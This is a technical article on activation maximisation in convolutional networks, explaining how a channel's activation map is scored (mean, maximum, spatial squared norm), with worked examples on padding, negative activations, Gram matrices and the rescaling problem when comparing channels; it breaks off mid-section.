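# Activation maximisation and top-k images in convolutional networks, and the spatial squared norm as a channel's score

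## Channels, activation maps and the definition of activation maximisation

Activation maximisation is a method for finding out what part of a neural network detects. A researcher chooses one part of the network (a unit) and searches for the input that maximises its output. If the highest-scoring inputs all show dog faces, the unit may well be a dog-face detector. The researcher can search a collection of existing images and keep the k images with the highest scores, called the top-k images. The search can also range over all possible images, using an algorithm that adjusts pixels step by step to produce a synthetic image. Many researchers call the method feature visualisation, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) treat the two names as synonyms in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*.

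Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, a family of neural networks for images. The unit people most often study in them is the channel, which is awkward to work with because its output for an image is a grid of numbers rather than a single number.

### How a filter produces an activation map

A colour image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes them through a series of layers, and each convolutional layer turns the grids it receives into new ones. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes the basic step. A small array of weights, the kernel, lies over one patch of the input. The network multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum into one cell of the output. The kernel then slides along, and the network repeats the calculation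 with the same weights until the kernel has crossed the whole input. If the input has several grids, each has its own kernel, and the network adds the results cell by cell. It also adds a constant, the bias.

The set of kernels behind one output grid is a filter. A filter applied at every position of its input is a channel, and the grid that it produces for one image, H cells high and W cells wide, is the channel's activation map. (Many papers say "feature map".)

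A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let 0 be black and 1 white, and take an image of 3 by 3 pixels with a white line down the middle and one stray white pixel in the corner. The kernel has two rows and two columns, and the bias is zero:

$$
\text{image}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\text{kernel}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\text{output}=\begin{pmatrix}-2&2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}
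$$

The kernel fits into four positions. At the top left it covers a black column and then a white one, so the sum is 0 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −2. At the top right the white column comes first, and the sum is 2. The kernel crudely detects vertical edges that are bright on the left and dark on the right, and the output shows where in the image these edges are.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the size of the output: an input of height $n_h$ and a kernel of height $k_h$ leave $n_h - k_h + 1$ rows, and the same holds for the width. The loss at the borders adds up. Ten layers of 5 by 5 kernels shrink an image of 240 by 240 pixels to 200 by 200, which throws away about 30% of it. Designers therefore often pad the input with a border of zeros. They may also move the kernel by more than one cell at a time, a distance known as the stride. With input size $i$, kernel size $k$, padding $p$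 and stride $s$, Dumoulin and Visin's general formula for the output size is

$$o=\left\lfloor \frac{i+2p-k}{s}\right\rfloor+1 .$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) describes a network of realistic size, built to classify photographs. Its fifth layer has 256 channels with 3 by 3 kernels. Each channel produces a map of 13 by 13 cells, or 169 numbers, for one photograph.

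After the sum comes a nonlinear function, usually the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which is $\max(x, 0)$. It leaves positive values alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}-2&2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

The value before ReLU is the pre-activation. It can be negative, and the −2 in the toy image indicates an edge that runs in the opposite direction to the one the filter detects. ReLU removes this information, so later layers receive only the rectified map. Researchers measure a unit's activation at different stages. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) defines it as the unit's total input plus its bias, which is the pre-activation.

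Many convolutional layers also end with max pooling, which shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Because each layer works on the output of the one below, a cell deep in the network depends on a sizeable region of the original image, called its receptive field.

The last few layers are usually fully connected. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of CaffeNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A fully connected neuron has a separate weight for every value in its input. It doesn't slide a filter across the input, so it computes one weighted sum and outputs one number.

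According to the textbook *Deep Learning*, a filter of M by M cells over C input grids has M²C weights and one bias, however large the image is. A fifth-layer channel in Zeiler and Fergus's network takes in 384 grids, so it has 3 × 3 × 384 = 3,456 weights, which the network applies at 13 × 13 = 169 positions. A fully connected neuron with the same input would need 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 weights to produce a single number. *Deep Learning* compares a filter to one hidden node of a fully connected network, since either can learn to detect only one kind of feature, so the channel's 169 numbers can be seen as the outputs of one detector at 169 positions.

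### The definition

Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, write the method in a form that covers all its versions:

$$x^* \in \underset{x \in \mathcal{X}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; f_\theta^{(l,j)}(x)$$

Here $x$ is an image, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of images the search can choose from, and $\theta$ is all the network's weights and biases. $f_\theta^{(l,j)}(x)$ is the output of unit $j$ in layer $l$ for $x$. "Argmax" means the input that maximises a function, not the maximum value, and the sign ∈ allows for ties. The search keeps $\theta$ fixed and varies only $x$, unlike training, which adjusts $\theta$ to suit a given set of images.

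Erhan and colleagues added a condition in 2009: the norm of $x$, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, had to equal a constant $\rho$. Without some limit of this kind the problem may have no solution. A unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$ before its nonlinearity, where $w$ holds its weights, so any image with $w \cdot x > 0$ scores higher still when every pixel value doubles. Once the norm is fixed, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

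$$w \cdot x \;\le\; \lVert w\rVert\,\rho, \qquad\text{with equality only at}\qquad x=\rho\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

The best input for a first-layer unit is therefore a scaled copy of its own weights. Displaying the weights as a picture shows this input, and people had long done this with first layers. Deeper units stack nonlinear functions and have no comparable formula, so their best inputs have to be found by search.

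The search method depends on $\mathcal{X}$. When $\mathcal{X}$ is a dataset, it is finite, so a computer can score every image and sort the results. The usual dataset is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 2012 training set holds 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. A single top-scoring photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the bird or the branch raised the score, so researchers look at several top-scoring images. Nguyen and colleagues describe using the top nine as common practice.

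When $\mathcal{X}$ is the continuous space of all pixel settings, its images cannot be sorted by score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The standard approach is gradient ascent, which starts from an image such as random noise and repeatedly adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises the unit's score. The result is a synthetic image.

Erhan and colleagues began with the first version, finding the samples that gave a unit its highest activation, but they then had to decide how many to keep and how to work out what the samples had in common. They reached the second version after observing that they had restricted themselves "needlessly" to existing data. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) still uses almost the same definition.

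### What can be maximised

The other free choice is the unit. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists the main options in an index notation that resembles program code. The layer index is n, the channel index is z and the class index is k. Here x and y are a cell's coordinates in the map, so x does not mean an image. A colon stands for every value of an index.

| Target | Notation | What it covers |
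|---|---|---|
| Neuron | `layer_n[x,y,z]` | one cell of one activation map |
| Channel | `layer_n[:,:,z]` | one whole activation map |
| Layer | `layer_n[:,:,:]²` | all the maps of a layer, squared |
| Class logit | `pre_softmax[k]` | the raw score of class k |
| Class probability | `softmax[k]` | the share of class k after normalisation |

The layer target is the one behind DeepDream, the hallucinatory pictures that Google engineers published in 2015. The two class targets belong to the output of a classifier. Its last layer gives each class a raw score, the logit $S_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

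$$P_c=\frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'}\exp S_{c'}}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised a class's logit rather than its probability $P_c$, because a search can raise $P_c$ by lowering the other classes' logits. If two classes have logits 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. Lowering the second logit to −3 raises that probability to 0.99, although the evidence for the first class has not changed. They also tried maximising the probability and got poorer images.

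Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from logits but are less sure why; it may just be harder to optimise through the softmax. Nguyen and colleagues, however, point out that an image which maximises the logit for "hartebeest" will probably also score high for "impala", a similar-looking antelope, and so may miss what distinguishes hartebeest. Maximising the softmax favours images on which the chosen class scores high relative to the other classes. Which target is right depends on whether the researcher wants to know what raises a class score or what sets the class apart.

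Inside the network, the usual choice is the channel, and Olah and colleagues made most of their images that way. The main argument for using channels is weight sharing. The same filter produces every cell of an activation map, so the neuron at row 3, column 8 detects the same thing as its neighbour at row 3, column 9. The score of a single neuron also depends on where that thing appears, so an image with a perfect dog face in the wrong corner would score low. (Padding makes cells at the border slightly different, a minor exception.) There are also far fewer channels than neurons. The fifth layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 43,264 neurons but only 256 channels, few enough for a person to look through pictures for all of them in an afternoon.

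The idea also works for networks without convolutions. Zhu and Cangelosi apply it to a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. They treat one position in that list as a channel and combine its values across all the tokens.

### Where the method came from

Nguyen and colleagues present activation maximisation as a 1950s neuroscience experiment repeated on an artificial neuron. In the original, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and one cell fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. The artificial version has a large advantage because a researcher who has the weights can compute exactly how each pixel affects the unit.

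Erhan and colleagues named the method in 2009. Their networks were small and had no convolutional layers, and the training images were handwritten digits and 12 by 12 patches of natural scenes. They ran each search from nine random starting points and were surprised to find that most led to roughly the same pattern. This was encouraging because a unit with a single dominant pattern is easy to describe. But on 20 by 20 patches the starting points no longer led to the same pattern, and they doubted that units could be described so simply on larger images, though they suggested that convolutional networks might make this possible.

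Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before. They maximised a class's logit minus a penalty on the image's norm, whereas Erhan had kept the norm fixed. Because each output neuron in a classifier is already labelled with a class, they didn't have to work out which neuron corresponded to which class, as they would have in a network trained without labels.

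Zeiler and Fergus returned to real images. They objected that synthesis needs a carefully chosen starting point and gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to an image that don't change its response. For each channel, they showed the image patches that produced the nine strongest activations in ImageNet's validation set, each beside a reconstruction of the structure in the patch that caused the activation. For one fifth-layer channel, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed the grass in the background.

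### One number from a grid

An argmax requires a way to rank outputs. Activation maps do not come with one, unlike the single-number outputs of a fully connected neuron.

The toy kernel is enough to show the trouble. Give it a second image in which every row fades from white through grey to black, with values 1, 0.5 and 0. Each of the four sums now comes to 1, so after ReLU the two images have these maps:

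$$
\text{line}:\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad
\text{fade}:\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

The line has the larger maximum entry, 2 compared with 1, while the fade has the larger sum of entries, 4 compared with 3. Both measures are reasonable readings of "responds most strongly", but they rank different images first.

Papers differ in how they measure a channel's activation from its map. Zeiler and Fergus reconstruct patterns from single strong entries, but when they slide a grey square over a photograph to see which regions matter, they track the map's activity summed over all positions. Olah and colleagues write a channel as `layer_n[:,:,z]`, which specifies which entries to include but not how to combine them. Nanfack and colleagues square every entry of the map and add the squares, a score they call the spatial squared norm.

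## The spatial squared norm as the score of an image

Write $A_p$ for the entry of a channel's activation map at position $p$, where $p$ runs over all H × W cells. The spatial squared $\ell_2$-norm, which Nanfack and colleagues define in section 3.1 of their paper, is then

$$S=\sum_{p}A_p^{2}.$$

The $\ell_2$-norm of a list of numbers, or its length as a vector, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The squared norm is that sum without the root, and "spatial" means that the sum runs over the positions in one channel's map.

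In the toy example, the line's map has entries 0, 2, 0 and 1, so its score is 0 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. The fade's map has four 1s, so its score is 4, and the line scores higher under S, as it does under the maximum.

Nanfack and colleagues state this choice without arguing for it. Reasons are easy to find, but they only show that a sum of squares is one of several sensible scores.

### Reasons for a sum of squares

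A score must at least turn each map into one number, so that a computer can sort the images. S does this without depending on where in the image the pattern lies, because a sum stays the same when its terms are rearranged. A dog's face at the top left of a photograph and the same face at the bottom right get nearly the same score. The scores may differ because a shift by a few pixels may not move the pattern by a whole number of cells, and part of the face may leave the frame. *MultiGrain* (2019), a paper on image recognition and retrieval, makes the same point about averaging a map, and it holds for any score that treats all cells alike. However, four strong cells in one block also score the same as four strong cells in the four corners, so S can't distinguish one large patch of grass from four small tufts.

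S is also zero only when every cell is zero, since squares cannot cancel each other. A plain sum can be zero for a map with nonzero cells if some are negative, as when a 2 and a −2 cancel. This matters in Nanfack and colleagues' experiments, which retrain a network to push the scores of a channel's top images towards zero. With a plain sum, the network could bring a score to zero while the channel still had large positive and negative values.

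S is also a differentiable function of the cell values, so a researcher can use it both to rank real images and to synthesise new ones by gradient ascent. Ranking doesn't require a smooth score, but gradient ascent uses the score's derivative with respect to each cell. The maximum isn't differentiable where two cells tie for the highest value, and the unsquared norm isn't differentiable at the all-zero map. Squaring also smooths out the kink in ReLU, because the slope of $\max(x,0)^2$ is $2\max(x,0)$, which falls to zero gradually.

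The most substantive reason is that S increases both with the height of the strongest response and with the number of cells that respond. A cell with the value 5 adds 25 to S, as much as twenty-five cells with the value 1. Under a plain sum, five such cells would be enough to match it, and under the maximum no number of them would. For a ReLU map that isn't all zeros, one can write this as a product:

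$$S=\Big(\sum_p A_p\Big)\times\frac{\sum_p A_p^2}{\sum_p A_p}.$$

The left factor is the channel's total activation. The right factor is the average activation, with each cell weighted by its own activation, so stronger cells count for more and cells with zero activation don't count.

Exponents other than 2 can also give a score these properties. A sum of cubes, or of absolute values raised to the power 1.5, would be a single smooth number that does not depend on location, is zero only for an empty map, and grows with height and extent. Squares have simpler algebra, which makes it easier to see what the score measures.

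### Mean, variance and bounds

Let $\mu$ be the mean of the map's entries and $\sigma^2$ their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Multiplying the variance by the number of cells and expanding the square gives

$$HW\sigma^2=\sum_p (A_p-\mu)^2=\sum_p A_p^2-2\mu\sum_p A_p+HW\mu^2 .$$

The plain sum of the entries is $HW\mu$, so the last two terms combine to $-HW\mu^2$. Rearranging,

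$$S=HW\,(\mu^2+\sigma^2).$$

An image can therefore score high because its map has a high mean or because the map is very uneven. If two maps have the same mean, the one whose cells vary more gets the higher score. The line's map has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.6875, so its score is 4 × (0.75² + 0.6875) = 5, as before.

S also puts limits on the strongest cell. Let $M$ be the largest entry of a map after ReLU, so that no entry is negative. One of the terms in S is $M^2$ and the others are at least zero. None of the terms is larger than $M^2$, and there are HW of them. Therefore

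$$M^2\;\le\; S\;\le\; HW\,M^2 .$$

S equals the lower limit when a single cell is active, and the upper limit when all cells are equally active. These limits are loose. If a map of 13 by 13 cells has S = 100, its strongest cell could have any value from 0.77 to 10. S alone doesn't distinguish a sharp local response from a weak one spread over the whole image, so it helps to look at the map as well.

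The gradient differs from those of the alternatives too. Raising one cell slightly changes each score at these rates:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_p}=2A_p,\qquad \frac{\partial \mu}{\partial A_p}=\frac{1}{HW},\qquad \frac{\partial M}{\partial A_p}=\begin{cases}1&\text{at the strongest cell}\\0&\text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

The formula for $M$ assumes that there is no tie. Every cell has the same influence on the mean. A cell's influence on S is proportional to its activation, so a cell with activation 6 has three times the influence of a cell with activation 2, and a cell with activation 0 has none. Gradient ascent on S therefore mostly strengthens cells that are already strongly active, which affects how synthetic images look.

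Papers and programs also score images by the norm $\sqrt S$, the mean square $S/HW$ or the root mean square $\sqrt{S/HW}$. When H and W are fixed, each of these increases with S, so they all rank a channel's images in the same order and select the same top-k images. The gaps between the images' scores do differ. If every activation doubles, $\sqrt S$ doubles and S quadruples. This difference matters only when comparing channels.

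### Three images and three different winners

Suppose that three images give a channel the following maps of 4 by 4 cells after ReLU:

$$
\text{A}:\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad
\text{B}:\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&5&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad
\text{C}:\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&3&3&0\\0&3&3&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

Image A has a faint trace of the channel's pattern everywhere. Image B has one very good match in one place, and image C has a fairly good match over a quarter of the map.

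| Score | Image A | Image B | Image C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.3125 | 0.75 | A, C, B |
| S | 16 | 25 | 36 | C, B, A |
| Maximum | 1 | 5 | 3 | B, C, A |

A researcher who kept only the top image would see a different picture with each score. If the channel detects a texture such as grass, a photograph covered in grass is a good example and will have a high mean. But so will an image that activates the channel weakly everywhere because of, say, its overall brightness. If the channel detects eyes, the best example may be an image with one clear eye, but it comes last under the mean because the other fifteen cells are empty and lower the average.

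*A Triplet-loss Dilated Residual Network for High-Resolution Representation Learning in Image Retrieval* (2023) describes the two drawbacks in similar terms. Taking the maximum can lose the information in all the other activations, while averaging makes the result less discriminating.

Image C scores highest under S, but not by much. If the single active cell of image B rose from 5 to 6, the two images would tie at 36. S combines the height and extent of the activation, and the exponent 2 sets how much weight each gets. Nothing about the channel itself determines this weighting.

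### The norms between the mean and the maximum

The mean, S and the maximum belong to one family. Mathematicians call it the p-norms, but since $p$ already stands for a position, let the exponent be $q$. For a map without negative entries,

$$\lVert A\rVert_q=\Big(\sum_p A_p^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

With $q=1$ the norm is the plain sum, which ranks images in the same order as the mean. With $q=2$ it is $\sqrt S$. As $q\to\infty$ it approaches the maximum $M$, and *Keep It SimPool* (2023) uses this limit to include max pooling in the family. By the same argument about bounds as before, the sum of powers lies between $M^q$ and $HW\,M^q$, so the norm lies between $M$ and $(HW)^{1/q}M$, and the factor $(HW)^{1/q}$ tends to 1. For 16 cells, this factor is 16 at $q=1$, 4 at $q=2$, 1.32 at $q=10$ and 1.03 at $q=100$.

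For the three images, the sums of powers are 16 for A, $5^q$ for B and $4\times3^q$ for C. Setting them equal in pairs gives the exponents at which the order changes:

| Exponent $q$ | Order of the images |
|---|---|
| from 1 to 1.26 | A, C, B |
| from 1.26 to 1.72 | C, A, B |
| from 1.72 to 2.71 | C, B, A |
| above 2.71 | B, C, A |

So some exponents other than 2 give the same order as S, but $q=3$ does not. The sums are then 16, 125 and 108, and image B already ranks first.

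The family is popular in image retrieval, where a system searches a large collection for, say, other photographs of the same building. Radenović, Tolias and Chum (2017), in *Fine-tuning CNN Image Retrieval with No Human Annotation*, proposed generalised-mean pooling, or GeM, which reduces each channel's map to

$$f=\Big(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_p A_p^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

Dividing the sum by HW gives the mean, which ranks images in the same order when all maps have the same size. GeM with $q=2$ is the root mean square, so it also ranks images as S does. Radenović and colleagues report that earlier retrieval systems had used both ends of the GeM family, with Razavian's group taking the maximum of each map and Babenko and Lempitsky taking the sum.

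Their own contribution was to learn the exponent during training. The formula is differentiable in $q$, so training can adjust $q$ along with the network's weights. When they trained the network VGG with one exponent for all channels, the exponent settled at 2.92. They report a clear gain in retrieval over fixed pooling methods. This is some evidence that a score between the mean and the maximum preserves useful information about an image, but they trained the exponent for matching photographs of the same object. Finding out what a channel detects is a different aim, and with an exponent of 2.92 image B would score higher than image C.

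Raising the exponent concentrates the score on fewer cells. In a map with one 5 and fifteen 1s, the strong cell makes up 25% of the plain sum, 62.5% of the sum of squares and 89% of the sum of cubes. *MultiGrain* describes the effect of exponents above 1 as higher contrast and a focus on the salient features of the image. Radenović and colleagues showed the effect by laying the powers of a map over the original photograph, and the highlighted regions shrank as the exponent rose. Dividing each $A_p^2$ by S gives each cell's share of the score, and laying these shares over the image shows which parts contributed most.

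Exponents below 1 have the opposite effect. *Geometric Mean Pooling for Equal-Weight Multiplicative Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that as the exponent approaches zero, the generalised mean becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of all n entries. A single zero entry then makes the whole score zero, so images B and C would both score zero and image A would rank first. The geometric mean is therefore a poor score for objects that fill only part of a photograph.

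### Which scores papers and software use

Researchers who study channels use all three scores. Zeiler and Fergus selected the image patches behind a channel's strongest single activations, which amounts to ranking by the maximum. This gives an exact place to look in each image. Radenović and colleagues likewise observe that max pooling takes one activation per map, which corresponds to one image patch the size of the receptive field.

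The mean is common in software for generating synthetic images. *Native Objectives*, a documentation page for the feature-visualisation library Lucent, gives the mean over all H × W positions as the default objective for a channel. Lucent's neuron objective uses a single cell, by default the one at the centre of the map. Users can also supply any differentiable function of the feature maps as an objective, including S. Xplique, a similar library, has a documentation page called *Feature Visualization*, which describes an objective for a whole layer. By default, this objective uses the "magnitude", which is the mean of the absolute values, but users can choose the ordinary mean instead.

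Squares appear in DeepDream, the target `layer_n[:,:,:]²` in Olah and colleagues' *Feature Visualization*. Written out for a layer whose channels have the index $z$, it is

$$\sum_z\sum_p A_{z,p}^{\,2}=\sum_z S_z .$$

DeepDream therefore maximises the sum of the scores S of all the channels in a layer. If the sum is restricted to one channel, the objective is that channel's spatial squared norm. This restriction is close to normal use. *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016), an example for the software library Keras, describes the technique as maximising particular layers and sometimes particular units within them.

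Google released its code in July 2015 and, in the announcement *DeepDream* (2015), invited people to supply a picture and choose which layers to enhance. The notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, describes the procedure as gradient ascent on the L2 norm of a layer's activations, but the code uses the gradient of half the squared norm. It sets the gradient at the chosen layer equal to the activations, and $A_p$ is the derivative of $\tfrac12\sum A_p^2$. The derivative of the unsquared norm would be $A_p/\sqrt S$. The two gradients differ only in length, and the notebook rescales every step to a standard size, so the difference has no effect on the picture.

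Some programs called DeepDream, however, don't square the activations. In the official tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, the program maximises the sum of the chosen layers' activations. Anyone who wants to reproduce a result therefore needs the formula as well as the method's name.

### Negative activations

Everything so far has assumed maps after ReLU. If S is computed before ReLU, the top-ranked image can be one to which the channel does not respond. For example, if a fourth image, D, has a pre-activation of −2 in all sixteen cells, each square is 4 and S is 64, which is higher than for A, B and C. But ReLU turns all sixteen cells into zeros, so the later layers receive nothing from this channel.

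The mean and the maximum don't have this problem, because both give image D a score of −2 and rank it last. Absolute values have the same problem. If applied to this channel's pre-activations, Xplique's "magnitude" would be 2 for image D, 1 for image A and less than 1 for the others.

A milder version occurs in the toy example. Before ReLU, the map of the white line has entries −2, 2, −2 and 1, and S is 13. After ReLU, S is 5. The two −2s, where the edge runs the wrong way for this filter, contribute 8 of the 13. Top-k images chosen by the pre-ReLU score could mix photographs that contain the channel's pattern with photographs that contain its opposite. People would see two unrelated themes and might conclude that the channel detects both, although it passes on only one.

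The remedy is to apply ReLU before squaring:

$$S^{+}=\sum_p \max(A_p,0)^2 .$$

For image D this is zero, and for A, B and C it changes nothing. The mistake is still easy to make, because software often treats the convolution and the ReLU as separate steps, and the convolution outputs pre-activations. Nanfack and colleagues don't specify whether their score uses values from before or after the ReLU. They do mention pre-activations in a different experiment, where they wanted the whole distribution of a neuron's values without the cut at zero.

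A researcher may also want to find the images that suppress a channel most. Ranking by the most negative mean lists those images separately, whereas S on pre-activations mixes them with images that activate the channel strongly. For signed maps, $M$ in the bounds on S must be the largest absolute value, so even a high S no longer guarantees that any cell is positive.

### The Gram matrix in style transfer

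S has another life in computer graphics. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, showed how to redraw a photograph in the style of a painting. They needed a numerical description of style, and they took it from the activation maps of a convolutional network. For each layer they computed a table with one row and one column per channel, called the Gram matrix. The entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is

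$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk},$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $k$. If $i$ and $j$ are the same channel, each term is a square, and $G_{ii}$ is S for that channel. The scores of all the channels in a layer thus stand on the diagonal of the matrix, and their total, which mathematicians call the trace, is the DeepDream objective.

Unlike S, the off-diagonal entries reflect whether two channels respond in the same places. Suppose that, for the same photograph, one channel has the map of image B and another has the map of image C. If the 5 falls on one of the 3s, as it does in the maps above, the pair's entry is 15. If the 5 falls elsewhere, the entry is zero. The diagonal scores are 25 and 36 in both cases.

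To transfer a style, Gatys and colleagues adjusted an image until its Gram matrices matched those of the painting. Images they made from these matrices alone reproduced the painting's colours and local structures but not the arrangement of the scene, because the matrices, like S, are insensitive to location by construction. This insensitivity is useful for style and usually harmless for explaining a channel, but S alone would not reveal, for example, that a channel detects sky only at the top of a photograph.

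*Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses* (Risser, Wilmot and Barnes, 2017) identifies another weakness of this method while examining why its textures often had uneven brightness and contrast. The paper derives the same identity as above, that for one channel the Gram entry divided by the number of positions is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$, so a texture can trade mean for variance without changing the entry.

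Risser and colleagues give the example of a uniformly grey image with the value $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.71, and an image that is half black and half white. If we treat each image as an activation map of sixteen cells, the grey one has sixteen entries of 0.71 and the other has eight 1s and eight 0s, so both have S = 8. Risser and colleagues fixed the instability by also matching the histogram of each channel's activations, that is, how many cells take each value. Anyone who ranks images by S can also compare histograms when two images have similar scores but seem to have little in common.

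They also compared several statistics directly and found that textures from Gram matrices were generally better than textures from mean activations. The improvement may come from the Gram matrix's off-diagonal entries, which pair different channels, so it isn't clear evidence for squares over means.

### Image size and padding

S is a sum over positions, so it grows with the number of positions. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) addresses the same problem for Gram matrices. If activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected mismatch between two matrices increases with the size of the maps, whatever the images show, and a fair comparison between layers has to divide out this increase. Under the same assumption, the expected value of S is HW, which is 169 for a 13 by 13 map and 676 for a 26 by 26 map.

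The usual correction is to divide by the number of cells, as *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (2016) does for the Gram matrix. For a single channel this turns S into the mean square. It works well for textures but less well for objects. Imagine a larger photograph whose map has 8 by 8 cells, four times as many as before:

| Map | S at 4 × 4 | S at 8 × 8 | Mean square at 4 × 4 | Mean square at 8 × 8 |
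|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every cell | 16 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| one 5, otherwise 0 | 25 | 25 | 1.56 | 0.39 |

A texture that fills the frame scores four times as high under S merely because the frame is larger. The mean square removes this advantage, but it lowers the score of a single object that has more empty space around it. No single divisor suits both cases. The simplest solution is to bring all images to the same size before scoring them, so that every map has the same number of cells. However, resizing changes how large each pattern is relative to the filter and may crop away part of the photograph.

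Padding affects S even when all images have the same size, because it adds positions to the map, and the cells there respond partly to the border of zeros. The toy kernel gives an extreme case. A completely white image of 3 by 3 pixels has no edges, so it produces only zeros and scores nothing. Now surround the image with one ring of black pixels. White pixels next to the black ring on the right form exactly the bright-to-dark edge that the kernel detects. After ReLU, the maps of the white image and of the earlier line image, padded in the same way, are

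$$
\text{white}:\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&2\\0&0&0&2\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad
\text{line}:\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0\\0&0&2&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

The blank white image scores 10 and the line only 8. Without padding the scores were 0 and 5, so padding has reversed the order.

Real networks are less affected by this. Their maps are larger, and programs commonly subtract an average colour from the image first, so a zero in the padding stands for that colour instead of black. The border still matters in deep layers. If a layer applies 3 by 3 kernels with one ring of padding and produces a map of 13 by 13 cells, the padding directly affects 48 of the 169 cells, or 28%. When several of a channel's top images have their largest squared values along the edge of the map, a researcher can leave the outer cells out of the sum and check whether the same images still rank highest.

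## Comparing the strength of different channels

Raw scores S can be compared within a channel but not between channels, because each channel has its own scale. In a table of one layer's scores, with a row for each image and a column for each channel, the highest score in a column identifies the image that excites that channel most. A researcher who wants to know which of 256 channels responds most to a single photograph can't find out by picking the highest score in its row.

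### The rescaling argument

Take one channel in a ReLU network, with weights $w$ and bias $b$. If $u_p$ is the patch of input under the filter at position $p$, the channel's activation there is

$$A_p=\max(w\cdot u_p+b,\;0).$$

The next layer multiplies this activation by some weight $v$ and adds the product to the contributions of the other channels. Now choose any number $c>0$ and multiply both $w$ and $b$ by it. Since $\max(cx,0)=c\max(x,0)$ for positive $c$, every activation grows by the same factor:

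$$\max(c\,w\cdot u_p+c\,b,\;0)=cA_p .$$

Then divide by $c$ every weight that the next layer applies to this channel. The two changes cancel, and the next layer receives what it received before:

$$\frac{v}{c}\times cA_p=vA_p .$$

All later values are therefore the same, and the two networks give identical outputs for every possible image. The channel's score, however, has changed:

$$S'=\sum_p (cA_p)^2=c^2S .$$

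Image C from the previous section had four cells with the value 3 and a score of 36. Scaling the channel by $c=3$ turns the cells into 9s and raises the score to 4 × 81 = 324. If a second channel scores 100 on the same image, it is the stronger of the two in the original network and the weaker in the rescaled one, although both networks produce the same outputs. The rescaled channel keeps its top-k images, because all its scores grow ninefold and their order stays the same.

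Max pooling between the layers doesn't affect the argument, since the largest of several values also grows by the factor $c$. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which standardises a channel's values over a batch of training images and then applies a learned scale and shift. If it comes just before the ReLU, the argument still holds, with the scale and shift in place of $w$ and $b$.

Training does settle on particular scales. For example, a penalty on large weights favours some values of $c$ over others. But it does so because of the size of the weights in two layers, which is no reason to think a score of 100 in one channel means a better match than a score of 36 in another.

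The argument is exact only for ReLU and similar functions. Many newer networks use the Gaussian error linear unit or GELU, a smoother function for which *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) gives the formula

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x)=\frac{x}{2}\left(1+\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt2}\right)\right),$$

where erf is the error function from statistics. GELU(3) is 3.00, while three times GELU(1) is 2.52, so rescaling one channel slightly changes the network's output. That removes the exact equivalence between the two networks, but it doesn't supply a common unit for their channels.

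### Four ways to normalise

A small example shows what the usual corrections do. Channels P and Q have these scores on a dataset of five images:

| Image | S of channel P | S of channel Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 140 |
| 3 | 4 | 120 |
| 4 | 0 | 80 |
| 5 | 0 | 60 |

On image 1, Q scores 100 and P scores 36, but 36 is P's highest score, while 100 is ordinary for Q.

A percentile expresses this. For channel $z$ and a dataset of $N$ images $x_i$, it is the share of images that score no higher than $x$:

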